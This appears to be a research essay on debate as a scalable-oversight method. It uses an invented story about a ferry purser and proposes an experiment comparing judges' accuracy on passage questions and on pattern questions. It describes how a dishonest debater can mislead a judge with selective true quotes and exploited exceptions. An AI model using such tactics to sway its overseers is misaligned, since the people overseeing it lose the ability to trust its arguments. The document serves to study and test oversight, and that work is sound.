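### Is the narrator telling the truth?

Suppose a ferry purser named Coyle narrates a story in which he blames his company's bankruptcy on its owner. In eleven scenes, people he works with stop talking when he comes in, and he always has an explanation: the deckhand is shy, the cook is deaf, the owner has a headache. Each explanation is believable, but a reader who has read all eleven realises that his colleagues distrust him, and begins to doubt his account of where the money went. A judge who hasn't read the story must decide whether Coyle's account is honest or hides his own part in the bankruptcy. The correct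 answer is that it hides his part.

Suppose the debate follows the NYU rules. The honest debater quotes the scenes with the deckhand and the cook, which uses up the quotes allowed for that turn, and says there are nine more scenes like them. The dishonest debater quotes a passage in which Coyle finds the fares three pounds short and pays the difference himself, and asks whether a thief would do that. The judge, who started at 50%, moves only to 55% on the correct answer, because two silences don't prove much.

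The judge asks whether there are eleven such scenes. The dishonest debater accepts nine but points out that the other two take place at a funeral, where nobody talks much. This debater also quotes a scene in which the cook fails to hear the ship's bell, so she is deaf. Both points are true, and the judge goes back to 50%. Under OpenAI's rules, an honest debater who challenged the claim about the cook could have lost the whole debate on that point.

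The judge could try to weigh the remaining scenes. If each of Coyle's nine explanations has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all nine are true is 13%. At 95% each, it is 63%. The verdict depends on which figure is closer, and the judge can't determine that from a few short quotes.

The honest debater then makes two better arguments. The first is that the passage about the three pounds is in Coyle's own words. The software can certify that he wrote them but not that he paid the money, and his honesty is in dispute. The judge can follow this without knowing the rest of the story. The second is that passengers who have never met Coyle chat with him freely, while nobody who works with him ever does, and the debater challenges the opponent to find an exception.

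If the story has no exception, the opponent can only repeat Coyle's explanations one by one. As with the claim that Hollis never sold a calf, the opponent's failure to produce a counterexample supports the claim, and the judge puts 85% on the correct answer. Compression works best here because the judge also understands why the explanations are suspicious. Shyness and headaches wouldn't make Coyle's colleagues fall silent while strangers kept talking.

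But suppose the story has an engineer who once tells Coyle all about his daughter's wedding. The opponent quotes that scene. The honest debater replies, correctly, that one friendly engineer doesn't explain nine silences. The scene would hardly change the mind of someone who has read the story. But the judge can't tell whether the engineer is an exception or one of many friendly colleagues whom the honest debater left out, so the judge's confidence drops to 60%.

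The probabilities are invented, but the difference between the two endings doesn't depend on their exact values. The debate works well when the honest debater can state the pattern as a rule without exceptions. Patterns in stories usually have exceptions, so the judge still has to do the weighing that the rule was supposed to replace.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could compare two kinds of question about the same stories: *passage questions*, whose answers are in one place, and *pattern questions*, like the one about Coyle, whose answers depend on many scenes. The raters' low agreement is a good reason to sort the questions by testing readers rather than by asking for opinions. The experimenters could give each of many readers a single page of a story. A question would count as a pattern question only if these readers did little better than guessing, whichever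 page they had, while nearly everyone who read the whole story agreed on the answer.

Each story would need two versions with opposite answers. For a passage question, the author could change one sentence. For a pattern question, the author would change small details in many scenes, so that Coyle's colleagues talked to him about as much as to anyone else. Each option would then be correct in only one version, so choosing the one that sounded more plausible wouldn't help judges.

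Different judges would see different parts of each debate. Some would read all of it, some only the quotes in story order, and some only the last disputed claim with the quotes about it, as in Ought's experiment. Others would read the debate with every quote and plot detail blanked out, leaving only the debaters' manner.

| If judges mainly rely on | Passage questions | Pattern questions |
|---|---|---|
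| Checking one step | Accurate even with only the last disputed claim | Near 50%, even with the whole debate |
| Weighing the argument | Accurate with the whole debate | Accurate with the whole debate, but much worse with only the last claim |
| Cues | Accurate even with the details blanked out | Equally accurate with the details blanked out |

Judges may well combine these methods, so the results would probably be less tidy than the table. The experimenters should also vary how much of the story the debaters may quote. If accuracy on pattern questions rose only once judges had seen a third of the story, debate would be working mainly as guided reading, which wouldn't help with material too large to read.

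The experiment would need about 140 independent verdicts on each kind of question to have a good chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 84% on passage questions to 70% on pattern questions. For each kind, that is nearly as many verdicts as NYU had debates between people, and it covers only the judges who read the whole debate. Having several judges read the same finished debate would require fewer debates, and Khan and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when judges couldn't ask questions. But those verdicts wouldn't be independent, because a bad argument could mislead everyone who read it.

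After the verdict, each judge could read the start of a scene that neither debater had mentioned and predict how it continues. In Coyle's story, the scene could start with Coyle walking into the engine room, where two stokers are talking. A judge who has understood the pattern should expect them to stop talking, while one who only noticed that one debater sounded evasive would have to guess.
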